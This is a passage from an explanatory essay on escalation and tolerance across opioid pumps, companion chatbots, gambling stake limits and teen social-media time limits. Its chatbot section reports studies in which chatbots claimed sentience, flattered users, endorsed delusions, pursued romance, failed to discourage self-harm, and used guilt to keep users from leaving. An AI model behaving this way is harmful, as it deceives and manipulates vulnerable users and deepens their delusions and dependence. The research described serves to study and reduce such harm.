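Suppose a pump has a demand dose of 1 mg of morphine, a six-minute lockout and an hourly limit of 8 mg. The lockout alone would allow about ten doses an hour, but the hourly limit reduces that to eight. A patient who presses 20 times over an hour gets 8 mg, and the pump records 12 unsuccessful presses. The patient can raise the total dose up to the limit by pressing more often, but cannot make any single dose stronger.

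A patient-controlled analgesia pump does not change its settings by itself. A clinician who sees many unsuccessful button presses has to find out why. The patient may be tolerant, but may also have a new complication, be anxious, or misunderstand how the button works. A program that raised the demand dose after every hour with many unsuccessful presses would treat all of these as tolerance.

The pump also has a safeguard that does not depend on its settings. Opioids usually make people drowsy before they dangerously slow breathing, and a patient who has fallen asleep stops pressing the button. The safeguard fails if a relative presses it for them, or if the pump also delivers a continuous background dose.

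Patients already taking opioids may need higher settings from the start. Patil and colleagues cite US Food and Drug Administration guidance under which a patient counts as tolerant above the equivalent of 60 mg of morphine a day. This rule is practical, but it is based on dose without measuring the patient's response. Two people on the same dose may differ greatly in pain relief and in how much their breathing slows.

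### When a higher dose makes the pain worse

Opioids can also make a person more sensitive to pain, a form of sensitization called opioid-induced hyperalgesia. It differs from tolerance, in which the drug relieves less pain than before, because the pain itself increases.

Two patients might each start with a pain level of 6 out of 10, which 10 mg of an opioid reduces to 2, and later report a 4 on the same dose. The first is tolerant, so the underlying pain is still 6 but the drug removes only 2 points. The second has hyperalgesia, so the drug still removes 4 points but the underlying pain has risen to 8. Doubling the dose might bring the first patient back to 2. It might briefly bring the second down to 3, but if the larger dose then raised the underlying pain to 10, that patient would end up at 5. In the small model, the second patient has a *k* above 1 because each extra point of relief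 eventually adds two points of pain.

Clinicians cannot tell these patients apart from a pain score and a dose record, so they look for pain that has spread beyond its original site, or for a light touch that has begun to hurt. They can also see what happens when the dose changes. If they suspect hyperalgesia, they may lower the dose gradually, switch to another opioid or add a different kind of painkiller, such as ketamine. Lowering the dose can cause withdrawal, which is painful, so the patient may feel worse before feeling better.

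Researchers have clearly shown that opioids can cause hyperalgesia in animals. In people, some of the best evidence comes from patients who received high doses of the short-acting opioid remifentanil during surgery. Researchers still dispute how often it affects people who take opioids for chronic pain. Parker and colleagues raise the possibility that the current from spinal cord stimulation could similarly make pain pathways more excitable in some patients. If they are right, turning up the stimulator would be the wrong response for those patients too.

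## Do chatbots escalate as a conversation or relationship goes on?

Some chatbots behave worse in long conversations. When researchers gave one model more of a real user's earlier conversation, its replies became more romantic and more delusional. There is much less evidence that chatbots escalate in response to a user's rising tolerance. In the largest trial to measure people's reactions over several weeks, users got somewhat tired of a warm chatbot, but they liked a very warm one less than a moderately warm one.

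### A stimulus with no catalogue

A chatbot writes each reply anew, so it cannot run out of stronger material, whereas a stimulator has a maximum current and a video feed can only recommend videos that exist. The chatbot's limits come from its training, any filters the company adds, and what the user will put up with. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes chatbots' appeal as getting exactly what you want with minimal effort.

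A chatbot can adapt in three ways. It bases each reply on the earlier messages in the conversation, known as the context. A memory feature can carry over what the user said in previous conversations. Developers also train models on people's ratings, so a style that pleased some users reaches everyone.

Training may already have made chatbots more intense for every user. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had a language model score 100 chatbot models released between 2023 and 2025 on how strongly they sought a relationship with the user, for example by simulating emotion or claiming lived experiences. Scores rose by about 0.95 points a year on a ten-point scale. This rise could have happened without any user becoming tolerant.

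Within a single conversation or relationship, a rise in intensity has three possible explanations:

- **Tolerance:** the user responds less than before, so the user or the chatbot turns up the intensity.
- **Mutual reinforcement:** the user and the chatbot each take the other's last message as encouragement to go further, and the user's response does not fade.
- **Context effects:** the model behaves differently because it has more text to work from, whatever the user feels.

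### Four weeks with a warm or cold chatbot

Kirk and colleagues tested how people's reactions to a chatbot change over time. They adjusted one model's internal activity to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal (−1) to strongly relationship-seeking (+1). They randomly assigned each of 2,028 UK adults to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points. About half of that change came from people growing to like the cold versions, whose ratings rose by 0.19 points per session. The rest came from habituation to warmth, which was small: ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points per session, or around 3 points over the month.

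Sadness when conversations ended rose by 1.9 points a week on average, and somewhat faster with the warmer versions. Opponent-process theory predicts this combination of a weaker first reaction and a stronger after-reaction. However, most of the increase in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access to the chatbot, and that alone could have made them sad. Kirk and colleagues classified 23% of participants as wanting the chatbot more while liking it less. They estimate that one more person would fall into this group for every 23 people who got a warm version instead of a cold one.

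The trial did not test escalation, because each person kept the same version throughout. Its results still suggest a limit to how far warmth can usefully increase. The moderately warm version (+0.5) was the most engaging and produced the most attachment, while people liked the warmest one less. A system that got warmer whenever interest faded would eventually put people off. The typical 2025 model was at about +0.28, so developers could still increase warmth somewhat before reaching that point. The most appealing level might also rise as people got used to warmth. To find out, researchers would have to increase the warmth for some participants partway through a trial.

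Memory made little difference to how much people liked the chatbot or became attached to it, though they clearly noticed when it remembered them. This is good evidence about short daily chats over a month, but it may not apply to people who talk to a companion chatbot for hours a day.

Two smaller pieces of evidence also count against assuming that everyone becomes dependent. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people to talk to Replika, a popular companion app, or to play word games for three weeks. According to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the word games were more habit-forming than Replika when researchers checked four weeks later. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) describes a four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI in which people who trusted the chatbot more at the start became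 more dependent on it. Both trials assigned people to use a chatbot, so they may have included few people who would seek one out when lonely.

### Compulsive use of companion apps

People who seek out companion chatbots sometimes find it very hard to stop using them. Shen and colleagues analyzed 334 Reddit posts and comments about addictive chatbot use, of which 197 described symptoms. Among those 197, 55% described being preoccupied with the chatbot, 23% described trying and failing to cut down, and 19% described feeling bad when they couldn't use it. The researchers compared these symptoms with a standard list of six components of addiction and found every component except tolerance.

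People describing their experiences on Reddit brought up withdrawal and relapse without being asked, but did not bring up tolerance. This is only weak evidence against tolerance, because they may not think to mention that the same chat no longer has the same effect. Much of the appeal seems to be variety. Users described an urge to keep trying new story ideas, and some ran several conversations with different versions of the same character. As with rotation in a feed, variety could keep a person interested without any increase in intensity, although the hours they spend would still raise the dose.

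Sexual roleplay is a likely place to find tolerance, for the same reasons as pornography. Shen and colleagues found 23 posts about compulsive sexual use. In one, a user frustrated by Character.AI's filters moved to an app without them and developed a compulsive habit. That is escalation, but the user seems to have wanted explicit material from the start. Others said they valued chatbots for very specific scenarios they couldn't find on pornography sites, which sounds more like a fixed taste than a rising one.

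Sometimes the chatbot goes further than the user wants. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) analyzed 17,053 quotations from 3,930 Reddit posts that a language model had classified as probably written by teenagers. The posts described comfort and a chance to rehearse difficult social situations, but also dependence, trouble at school, and characters that drifted into unwanted romance or sex. Rising tolerance cannot explain escalation that the user is trying to prevent. Users also felt guilt or grief even when they knew the companion was artificial.

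In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), participants became dependent on a companion chatbot after confiding in it and receiving support, and some increasingly turned to it for help with personal difficulties. This is an increase in use, but the conversations did not necessarily become more intense.

Companies can also build escalation into the product, for example by unlocking more intimate behavior as the user reaches higher levels. Intimacy would then increase with use even if the user was happy at level one, much as a VIP scheme can raise a gambler's spending. Apps can also manipulate users when they try to leave. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* summarizes an audit in which five of six companion apps responded to goodbyes with manipulative tactics, such as guilt or hints about what the user would miss. These tactics kept people talking longer.

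### Chat logs from people who became delusional

The most alarming reports concern people who came to believe, over weeks of conversation, that they had made a historic discovery or brought a chatbot to life. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected the logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm, many of them through a support group called the Human Line Project. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Where the model is known, it is mostly OpenAI's GPT-4o.

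The researchers listed 28 behaviors and had a language model check every message for them. Its labels matched those of the majority of human raters on 78% of a test sample. In 21% of its messages, the chatbot implied that it was sentient, and in 37.5% it attributed grand significance to the user or their ideas. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to do the same within its next three messages.

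Conversations continued for more than twice as long, on average, after a message expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, as after other messages. Claims of sentience and grand significance also predicted longer conversations. The analysis controlled for how far through the conversation each message came, but the direction of cause remains unclear. A declaration of love may keep someone talking, but someone who already plans to talk for a long time may also be more likely to make one.

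We can't tell from these 19 logs how common delusional spirals are. The participants came forward because they had been harmed, and nobody knows how many other people had similar conversations without harm. Moore and colleagues also left out logs with no sign of delusions, which is why every participant showed delusions. Without logs from unharmed users, we don't know whether romance and flattery were more common in these conversations than in harmless ones.

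### Does the user or the chatbot drive the spiral?

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) uses logs from 19 such users to estimate how delusional messages from each side affect later ones. In the paper's model, each message that endorses a delusion adds to an influence that fades over time but builds up if new delusional messages arrive before it has gone. This resembles the small model of tolerance, except that the accumulated influence makes further delusional messages more likely.

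The researchers estimated four kinds of influence. The half-life is how many turns the affected party takes before half of a message's influence has faded.

| Influence | Half-life | Average accumulated influence (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 0.46 turns | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 0.81 turns | 0.38 |
| User on their own later messages | 2.40 turns | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 2.52 turns | 1.09 |

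Users had a strong but brief effect on the chatbot. The chatbot's own earlier messages had the largest accumulated influence, roughly tripling the odds of another delusional message. Once a model had agreed with a delusion, it tended to stay consistent with what it had written.

The model fitted the data much better when it allowed the chatbot to influence the user. This supports mutual reinforcement over the view that chatbots merely echo people who would have become delusional anyway. It isn't proof, because something outside the conversation, such as several nights without sleep, could make a user's messages more delusional shortly after the chatbot's did. The analysis also recorded only whether each message endorsed a delusion, so it could detect delusional messages becoming more frequent but not the delusions becoming more extreme.

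### What a longer context does to the model

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest test of context effects because the user could not react to the tested model's replies. It used 677 stretches of conversation, 589 of them unique, from 18 users who had experienced delusions. Most were close to the maximum of 20 messages. After each user message, the researchers asked a new model to reply, then returned to the original transcript for the next test. Another language model checked the replies for 16 behaviors.

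The table shows how often several of the models produced four of these behaviors. Researchers tested each behavior on its own set of conversations.

| Model | Endorsed a delusion | Implied it was sentient | Expressed romantic interest | Discouraged self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original transcripts | 85.4% | 81.1% | 90.8% | 28.0% |
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 45.4% | 50.0% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 13.9% | 21.1% | 70.0% |
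| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 27.3% | 31.1% | 47.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 50.2% | 59.2% | 37.4% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 66.2% | 71.9% | 37.4% |

The original rates are so high partly because the researchers chose stretches of conversation that showed these behaviors. Even GPT-4o, which had written most of the original replies, did much better when it answered the same messages again. The large differences between the newer models are more informative. Developers have released others since, so the rates show how much models can differ but not how current ones behave.

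The researchers then gave GPT-5.4 more of the preceding conversation. With 350 extra messages, it failed to discourage self-harm 41.1% of the time, up from 30.0%. Each extra 100 messages raised the rate of relationship-building behavior by about 6 percentage points and of delusional behavior by about 4. Flattery and similar behavior did not clearly change. These estimates control for how often the same behavior had already appeared in the conversation, so the model was not simply copying a larger number of examples.

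This is strong evidence that context alone can make a chatbot's replies more intense, because no user was present to become tolerant. It is weaker evidence that length is the cause, because the extra messages came from the same troubled conversations, and 350 messages about recipes might have had no effect. Content does matter. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) compares matched conversations in which the user becomes more distressed, with and without delusional ideas. It describes a model that recognizes the risk and intervenes when the user has no delusional ideas, but treats self-harm as meaningful when the user does.

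Models also differ in how they change over a conversation. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each, with a language model playing a user who held conspiratorial or delusional beliefs. In the ordinary chat interface, GPT-4o and GPT-5 suggested outside help about equally often overall. But GPT-4o's suggestions peaked at the fourth turn and then declined, while GPT-5's became more frequent as the conversation went on.

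The same audit shows why results from one setting may not carry over to another. Researchers usually test models through an API, which lets other software use the model, rather than through the app most people use. GPT-4o showed almost twice as much harmful behavior through the API as in the app, while GPT-5 showed somewhat less through the API than in the app. Within two months, GPT-5's behavior through the API also went from about ten times as much harmful as helpful behavior to the opposite. DelusionEval used transcripts from real users, but its tests did not reproduce the full apps, so its exact rates may not match what users see.

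Neither study tested memory, which could carry a spiral from one conversation to the next. Some users in the delusion logs created their own substitute for it. One asked the chatbot for a message that would preserve its personality, then pasted it into each new conversation and kept developing it. New conversations normally start at a mild level, but this user started each one close to where the last had ended.

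### Telling the explanations apart

Context effects are the easiest of the three to establish, because researchers can replay a conversation without a user. Tolerance and mutual reinforcement are harder to separate because both involve the user, but they should differ in how the user reacts to repetition. Suppose a chatbot tells someone every day that their theory will change physics. If the person is becoming tolerant, the tenth time should affect them less than the first, and they may start seeking stronger praise. If the person and the chatbot are reinforcing each other, the tenth time should affect the person at least as much as the first.

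The existing analysis of the logs cannot show whether users' responses fade, because Mehta and colleagues assumed that a chatbot message has the same initial effect on a given user whether it comes early or late. They could fit a model in which the effect changes over time, but it would still measure what users wrote rather than what they felt, and a person may keep repeating a belief that no longer excites them.

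The data so far support context effects in at least one model and make it plausible that chatbots and users reinforce each other in severe cases. The best evidence that a chatbot's appeal fades comes from a trial of ordinary adults that never raised the intensity. Nobody has yet shown that a chatbot became more intense because a particular user's response had faded.

### What developers have changed

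In August 2025, after reports of suicides, OpenAI described plans to refer users in distress to crisis services and to have people review conversations when someone might be in physical danger. It has also begun routing sensitive conversations to models that reason before they answer. Character.AI ended open-ended roleplay for users under 18. Moore and colleagues note that chatbot providers often say they do not optimize for time spent, though a model trained on users' ratings could still learn habits that keep people talking.

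Newer OpenAI models behave better on these tests. Kirgis and colleagues found that in the chat app, GPT-5 showed about a third as much harmful behavior as GPT-4o, though it still flattered the user almost once per reply. In *DelusionEval*, GPT-5.4 almost never endorsed a delusion. Progress has not been steady, since GPT-4o did worse than the older GPT-4 Turbo. More reasoning made no clear difference to GPT-5.4's delusional replies, which casts some doubt on routing conversations to reasoning models as a remedy, although a reasoning model might still handle an emergency better.

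Because the chatbot's earlier replies influenced its later ones so strongly, Mehta and colleagues recommend testing whether a model can recover after it has agreed with a delusion. Most tests only check whether it avoids agreeing in the first place. Another approach is to make the chatbot hold back, using the same information about the user that could let it escalate. In *AI Psychosis* (2026), researchers adjusted the chatbot's replies based on a score of how delusional the user's current language was, which substantially weakened the amplification they had seen over a conversation.

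## Do fixed limits stop escalation?

A fixed limit can stop one quantity from rising, as long as the user cannot remove it. Escalation may continue in anything the limit does not cover, such as the speed of play, the time spent or the use of other products. Gambling is the best-tested case. When Britain cut the maximum stake on betting terminals, revenue from the restricted games collapsed, but some of the play moved to faster games. Limits that users choose for themselves or can easily dismiss have had much smaller effects. It is too early to judge the new time limits on social media for teenagers.

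### What a limit can cap

Limits differ in what they cap, who sets them and who can lift them.

| Limit | What it caps | Who sets it | Who can lift it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum stake on British online slots | Intensity | Law | Nobody |
| Minimum time per spin on those slots | Speed, and therefore dose | Regulator | Nobody |
| Norway's monthly loss limit | Dose, in money | State-owned operator | Nobody, but players can choose a lower limit |
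| Deposit limit on a betting account | Dose, in money | Usually the player | The player, often after a delay |
| Meta's two-hour limit for teenagers | Dose, in time | Legal settlement | A parent |
| Advice to lengthen runs by at most 10% | Rate of increase | The runner | The runner |

A cap on the rate of increase only slows escalation, and it may not even do that. In the small model, intensity at *k* = 1.2 eventually grows by about 2% per step, so a cap of 10% per step would never take effect.

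If only intensity is capped, the total dose can still rise through longer or more frequent use, and if only the dose is capped, each item can still become stronger. An opioid pump avoids this problem by limiting intensity, frequency and dose. Few consumer products limit all three.

### Britain's betting terminals

Fixed-odds betting terminals, which are touch-screen machines in British betting shops, used to offer roulette at up to £100 a spin, with a spin every 20 seconds. In 2015, the government began requiring customers to identify themselves or go to the counter before staking more than £50. Its evaluation the following year found that many players had responded by staking just under £50 and playing for longer, so the total amount they gambled fell by less than the size of their stakes.

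In April 2019, the government cut the maximum stake on these games to £2. The same terminals offered slot games, which already had a £2 limit but took only 2.5 seconds a spin. The table shows what a person could expect to lose by playing nonstop at the maximum stake, assuming the slot game keeps 10% of the money staked.

| Game | Maximum stake | Staked per hour | Share kept by the game | Expected loss per hour |
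|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roulette before the cut | £100 | £18,000 | 2.7% | £486 |
| Roulette after the cut | £2 | £360 | 2.7% | About £10 |
| Slot game | £2 | £2,880 | 10% | £288 |

Few people play at these extremes, but the comparison shows that losses can rise greatly even under a stake limit. A player who switched from £2 roulette to £2 slots could lose about 30 times as much per hour without making a larger bet.

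Some players did switch. Revenue from the roulette games nearly disappeared, while revenue from slot games on the same terminals rose, but not enough to make up for the loss. The bookmaker William Hill announced plans to close about 700 shops. As soon as the cut took effect, two other bookmakers, Paddy Power and Betfred, introduced roulette-like games outside the terminals with stakes of up to £500. They withdrew the games when the Gambling Commission, Britain's regulator, objected.

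This is good evidence that the cut reduced spending on the terminals, but much weaker evidence that it reduced harm. The cut applied throughout Great Britain at once, so there was no similar region to compare, and the pandemic closed betting shops less than a year later. Online slot revenue rose over the following years, but it had been rising before the cut, and lockdowns probably increased it further. Some former roulette players may have moved online, but it is impossible to tell how many from the revenue totals.

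An Australian experiment gives some reason to think that players don't fully compensate for lower bet limits. Louise Sharpe and her coworkers observed 779 people on slot machines in ordinary clubs and hotels. On machines with a maximum bet of $1 instead of $10, people played for less time, made fewer bets and lost less. If they had needed a fixed amount of excitement, they would probably have played longer. However, the study covered only single sessions, so it could not detect compensation over several weeks.

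### The 2025 limits on online slots

Online slots in Britain had no legal maximum stake until April 2025, when the government set a limit of £5 a spin. A £2 limit for people aged 18 to 24 followed in May. The regulator already required each spin to last at least 2.5 seconds. Someone playing at the £5 limit could still stake £7,200 an hour and, if the game kept 5% of stakes, expect to lose £360.

In the first months after the change, operators' revenue from slots was higher than a year earlier. The limits may still have worked. Most players were already betting well below £5, so the limits directly affected only a minority, and growth in revenue from everyone else could hide a large fall in revenue from that group. An evaluation would need to follow the accounts of people who used to bet more than the new maximum and check whether they now play for longer or have moved to other games.

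The age rule could be a cleaner test. People aged 24 and 25 are alike in most respects, but 25-year-olds can bet two and a half times as much per spin. If stake limits reduce losses, heavy players' losses should rise when they turn 25. If younger players make up for the lower limit by playing longer, their losses should change little at 25 and their playing time should fall.

### Deposit limits and loss limits

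A deposit limit caps how much money a player can add to an account in a day, week or month. It covers every game on the site, so switching from roulette to slots doesn't get around it. But most deposit limits are voluntary, and few people set one low enough to restrict them.

Ekaterina Ivanova and her coworkers randomly assigned 4,328 new online slots customers in Finland to receive either a prompt to set a deposit limit, at one of three points around sign-up, or no prompt. The prompted customers were more likely to set limits, but over the next three months they lost about as much as the others. Customers could choose any amount, and a limit well above what someone would have deposited anyway has no effect. Since October 2025, British operators have had to prompt new customers to set a limit before their first deposit. This trial suggests that the prompts alone will not reduce losses much.

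Prompting existing customers may be even less effective. Robert Heirene and Sally Gainsbury sent messages about deposit limits to customers of Australian betting sites, in a trial of about 32,000 people. Fewer than 1% of recipients set a limit. Those who did later lost less, but they may already have been planning to cut back.

The design of the menu affects how high a limit people choose. In a trial by Britain's Behavioural Insights Team, customers chose much lower limits when the menu did not suggest very large amounts. A company can therefore let customers choose their own limit while steering them toward one so high that they will never reach it.

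Norway went much further, removing slot machines from shops and other public places in 2007. Its state-owned operator, Norsk Tipping, introduced replacements in 2009 that required players to identify themselves with a card and capped losses at 400 kroner a day and 2,200 a month. Ingeborg Lund surveyed players before and after the 2007 removal and found that they gambled less and reported fewer problems, with no sign that most had switched to other games. Because she studied the ban, her results don't measure the effect of the loss limits on the later machines.

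In 2016, Norsk Tipping limited each customer's losses across all its games to 20,000 kroner (roughly $2,000) a month. University of Bergen researchers estimated from surveys that 0.9% of the population were problem gamblers in 2015, 1.4% in 2019 and 0.6% in 2022. The rise between 2015 and 2019 suggests that the limit was not the main influence on these rates. Norway also tightened other rules during these years, and the pandemic changed how people gambled. The limit would also come too late for many people, who could get into serious trouble by losing much less.

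How much gambling a limit covers seems to matter as much as the amount. Norsk Tipping runs most legal gambling in Norway, so one limit can cover nearly all of it, except for foreign websites. During the pandemic, Sweden temporarily limited online casino deposits to 5,000 kronor a week, but the limit applied to each company separately, so someone with accounts at four companies could deposit 20,000 kronor a week. Germany avoids this by applying a standard limit of €1,000 a month across all licensed operators.

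### Trials of screen-time limits

Letting people set their own limits can modestly reduce their social media use. Hunt Allcott and his coworkers gave about 2,000 American adults an app that let them set daily limits on their phone use. Over 12 weeks, people with access to the limits used Facebook, Instagram and similar apps for about 22 minutes (16%) less per day. This was a large randomized trial, so the effect is probably real. Because the limits were voluntary, the result also suggests that many people were using these apps more than they wanted to.

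Stricter limits have produced some benefits in small trials. Melissa Hunt's group asked 143 students either to carry on as usual or to spend no more than ten minutes a day on each of three platforms. After three weeks, the students with limits reported less loneliness, and those who had started with more symptoms of depression also reported less depression. But the students knew which group they were in, which could have affected what they reported.

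A limit that the user can dismiss may do almost nothing. TikTok introduced a default limit of 60 minutes for teenagers, after which they could enter a passcode and continue. According to internal documents quoted in a Kentucky lawsuit, the tool reduced average use from 108.5 to 107 minutes a day.

Even binding limits may be hard to enforce across a whole country. In 2019, China restricted minors to 90 minutes of online games on most days. David Zendle and his coworkers analyzed billions of hours of play and found no credible fall in heavy gaming afterwards. Their data did not distinguish minors from adults, so they could have missed a fall among minors.

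None of these studies measured whether people chose more intense material in the time the limits allowed. The limits may have reduced use while intensity rose or stayed the same.

### Meta's settlement with US states

In August 2026, Meta settled a lawsuit by 47 US states, the District of Columbia and three territories over harm to young users of Instagram and Facebook. The company admitted no wrongdoing and agreed to pay up to about $17 billion. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the main limits for users under 18:

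- A default limit of two hours a day, which only a parent can lift.
- A default block on use between midnight and 6 a.m., which also requires a parent to lift.
- No notifications overnight or during school hours by default.
- The option of a feed without personalized recommendations.

The two-hour limit covers Facebook and Instagram together. Meta (2026) says it will also count time on a teenager's other accounts if it detects them. Prompts will appear after every 15 minutes of continuous use and when the day's total reaches 60 and 90 minutes. Direct messages are exempt from the time limit and the overnight block.

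According to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026), the judgment took effect on August 27 and gave Meta six months to make most of the product changes. Researchers cannot yet evaluate the effect of these changes because most are not due until late February 2027.

The two-hour limit exempts videos and audio of at least 22 minutes, as the digital rights group EFF (2026) explains, so it could shift use instead of reducing it. A teenager could watch short videos for two hours and then long ones until midnight. The exemption makes some sense, because a documentary is less likely than a stream of short clips to keep someone scrolling without thinking. But it also gives Meta a commercial reason to recommend longer videos to teenagers close to the limit.

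Teenagers could also move to other companies' apps, as Meta says they do when one app restricts them. Meta has an obvious interest in seeing its competitors restricted, but the gambling evidence makes the claim plausible. About $5 billion of the payment depends on rivals accepting similar terms. If they do, the overnight block will run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. and the daily limit will fall to one hour. Meta describes this as one hour per app, which would still allow two hours a day for a teenager who uses both Facebook and Instagram.

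### TikTok's agreement with Alabama

TikTok settled a similar lawsuit with Alabama a month later. CBS News' *TikTok settles Alabama lawsuit over youth safety concerns* reports that teenagers in the state will have a two-hour daily limit, a block from midnight to 6 a.m., prompts to pause, and the option of a non-personalized feed. Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, judges TikTok's product commitments considerably weaker than Meta's, although these terms look much like Meta's. Alabama receives $116.2 million at first, and another $183.8 million if enough other states settle with TikTok.

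A teenager in Alabama could still spend two hours a day on Meta's apps and another two on TikTok without reaching either limit, and time on YouTube would add to that. A cap on total time would require companies to share usage data or the phone to enforce the limit.

### Two hours of what?

Neither settlement directly limits how intense a feed can become within the allowed time. In PBS's *With time limits and stronger age checks, Meta's new rules for kids*, Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director who testified against the company, compares the time limit to allowing two hours of cigarettes a day. He objects that what the apps deliver is still just as bad for the user. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because less smoking does less damage and Meta has agreed to keep its existing restrictions on content for teenagers. But he is right that time and content are separate problems. Two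 of Amnesty International's three test accounts on TikTok reached suicidal videos well within two hours.

The time limit does change Meta's incentives a little. Once a teenager regularly reaches two hours, a more compelling feed can't increase their short-video time on those days. But it can still bring them back for the full two hours the next day, and increase use among teenagers who spend only 40 minutes.

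A non-personalized feed deals with escalation more directly. It shows posts from friends and followed accounts in chronological order, so it cannot adapt as a user's response fades. But teenagers have to choose it. According to Lowenstein's *Meta's Historic Settlement with State Attorneys General*, New York's rules are stricter and prohibit algorithmically curated feeds for minors unless a parent consents. Neither approach would stop a teenager from following more extreme accounts.

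### Objections on enforcement and free speech

The limits work only if Meta can tell who is a teenager. Even after two years, the settlement allows its age checks to classify up to 10% of 16- and 17-year-olds as adults, which would leave them with no time limit. That figure excludes teenagers who deliberately evade the checks. The settlement sets no maximum for adults misclassified as teenagers, and EFF notes that adults who refuse an age check on a new account will get the teenage restrictions. EFF would prefer to give people of all ages good tools for limiting their own use. That would respect users more, but the trials of voluntary limits suggest it would reduce use less.

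Jennifer King of Stanford University notes that Meta's teen social media settlement does not address infinite scroll, and Meetali Jain of Tech Justice Law argues that it relies too heavily on parents (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*). An independent auditor will check Meta's compliance, but the public will probably not see the reports. Supporters think the terms are still a large improvement. Holly Grosshans of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, said in an interview that the terms include many of the protections her organization has sought, such as safe defaults and meaningful time limits (Jackson, 2026, *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*).

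The free-speech objection is that states used a settlement to obtain what courts might not let them impose by law. Virginia passed a law setting a one-hour daily default limit for users under 16. It took effect in January 2026, but a federal judge blocked its enforcement in February because it probably violated the First Amendment (Kalau, 2026, *A federal judge temporarily blocked enforcement of Virginia's one-hour default limit*). In August, two days before the Meta settlement, a divided appeals court refused to let Virginia enforce the law (MediaPost, 2026, *Appeals Court Rejects Virginia Bid To Enforce Social Media Time Limits*).

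Kosseff (2026), in *The First Amendment Problems With Meta's $17 Billion Deal*, calls the settlement "jawboning", meaning that a government pressures a company to restrict speech that the government could not restrict itself. Kosseff doubts that Meta agreed voluntarily, because it had warned that it could face up to $1.4 trillion in liability. He also argues that Meta cannot waive its users' rights. IAPP's *A view from DC* argues instead that a voluntary agreement does not face the same First Amendment objections, and adds that the exemption for direct messages keeps teenagers in contact with people who could help them in an emergency.

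Kosseff's point about users seems stronger, because the teenagers and adults the limits affect were not parties to the deal. But the law is unsettled. Law360's *11th Circ. Says Fla. Can Enforce Social Media Teen Ban* reports that a different appeals court has allowed Florida to enforce its own restrictions on children's use of social media.

### What the European Union has proposed

European regulators have put more emphasis on product design. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (February 2026), the European Commission named infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and highly personalized recommendations as addictive features. It found that TikTok's screen-time tools did not seem effective because they were easy to dismiss, and that its parental controls required time and skill from parents.

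The Commission thinks TikTok needs to change its basic design, for example by disabling infinite scroll over time, introducing effective breaks, including at night, and adapting its recommender system. Unlike a time limit, a change to the recommender could reduce intensity as well as dose. The findings are preliminary, and TikTok rejected them as false and without merit and said it would contest them. The Commission reached a similar preliminary view about Facebook and Instagram in the summer, according to e-Enfance's *Meta forced to strengthen protection for teenagers in the United States*.

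That case relies on the Digital Services Act, an existing law about online platforms. In November 2026, the Commission also proposed a Digital Fairness Act, which would replace the EU's main law on unfair commercial practices. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) explains that it would ban deceptive and manipulative interfaces outright. The proposal would also treat a person's decision to keep using a service as a commercial decision, so consumer law could apply even when nobody buys anything.

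The proposal is milder on addictive features. Article 17 covers autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, streaks and some interactions with AI. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), who works for the advocacy group European Digital Rights, writes in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that it mostly requires companies to let users turn these features off. The Commission considered requiring companies to turn them off by default but rejected this, partly because it would disrupt business models and consumers' experience. Domínguez de Olazábal argues that this leaves people to protect themselves from features that companies have carefully tested on them. She expects confusing settings that frustrate everyone, as happened with cookie banners.

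The results on deposit limits and TikTok's 60-minute prompt support her criticism, because few people use protections that take effort and many dismiss those that appear automatically. An off switch could still help people who already want to stop, unless tolerance has made stopping too unpleasant.

The Commission has also proposed a KIDS Act. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) note in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that the two proposals differ in scope but are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in the provisions that would have legal force. Both still need approval from the European Parliament and the member states' governments, which could change the requirements.

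### The same limit for everyone, or a personal one?

A uniform limit is easy to explain and check, but it fits few people well. A limit of two hours a day would let a teenager who now spends 30 minutes quadruple their use, while one who spends five hours would have to cut three at once. In the small model, too, a ceiling that one user never reaches can leave another with no felt effect.

A personal limit can take effect sooner, as long as the system doesn't calculate it only from past use. Suppose an app allows each user 10% more than their average daily use in the previous month, to leave room for variation. A user who starts with a limit of 60 minutes and always reaches it will have a limit of 66 minutes the next month and about 188 minutes after a year. If tolerance is pushing their use up, the limit will rise with it, and the app will never flag the increase as unusual.

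Without the 10% margin, the limit could not rise by itself, because the user's average could never exceed it. Overrides would still raise the limit if the app counted the extra time. If a parent allowed an extra 15 minutes every other day, the average would be 7.5 minutes above the limit, and the limit would rise by 7.5 minutes a month, from 60 minutes to 150 after a year. The app could prevent this by leaving overrides out of the calculation.

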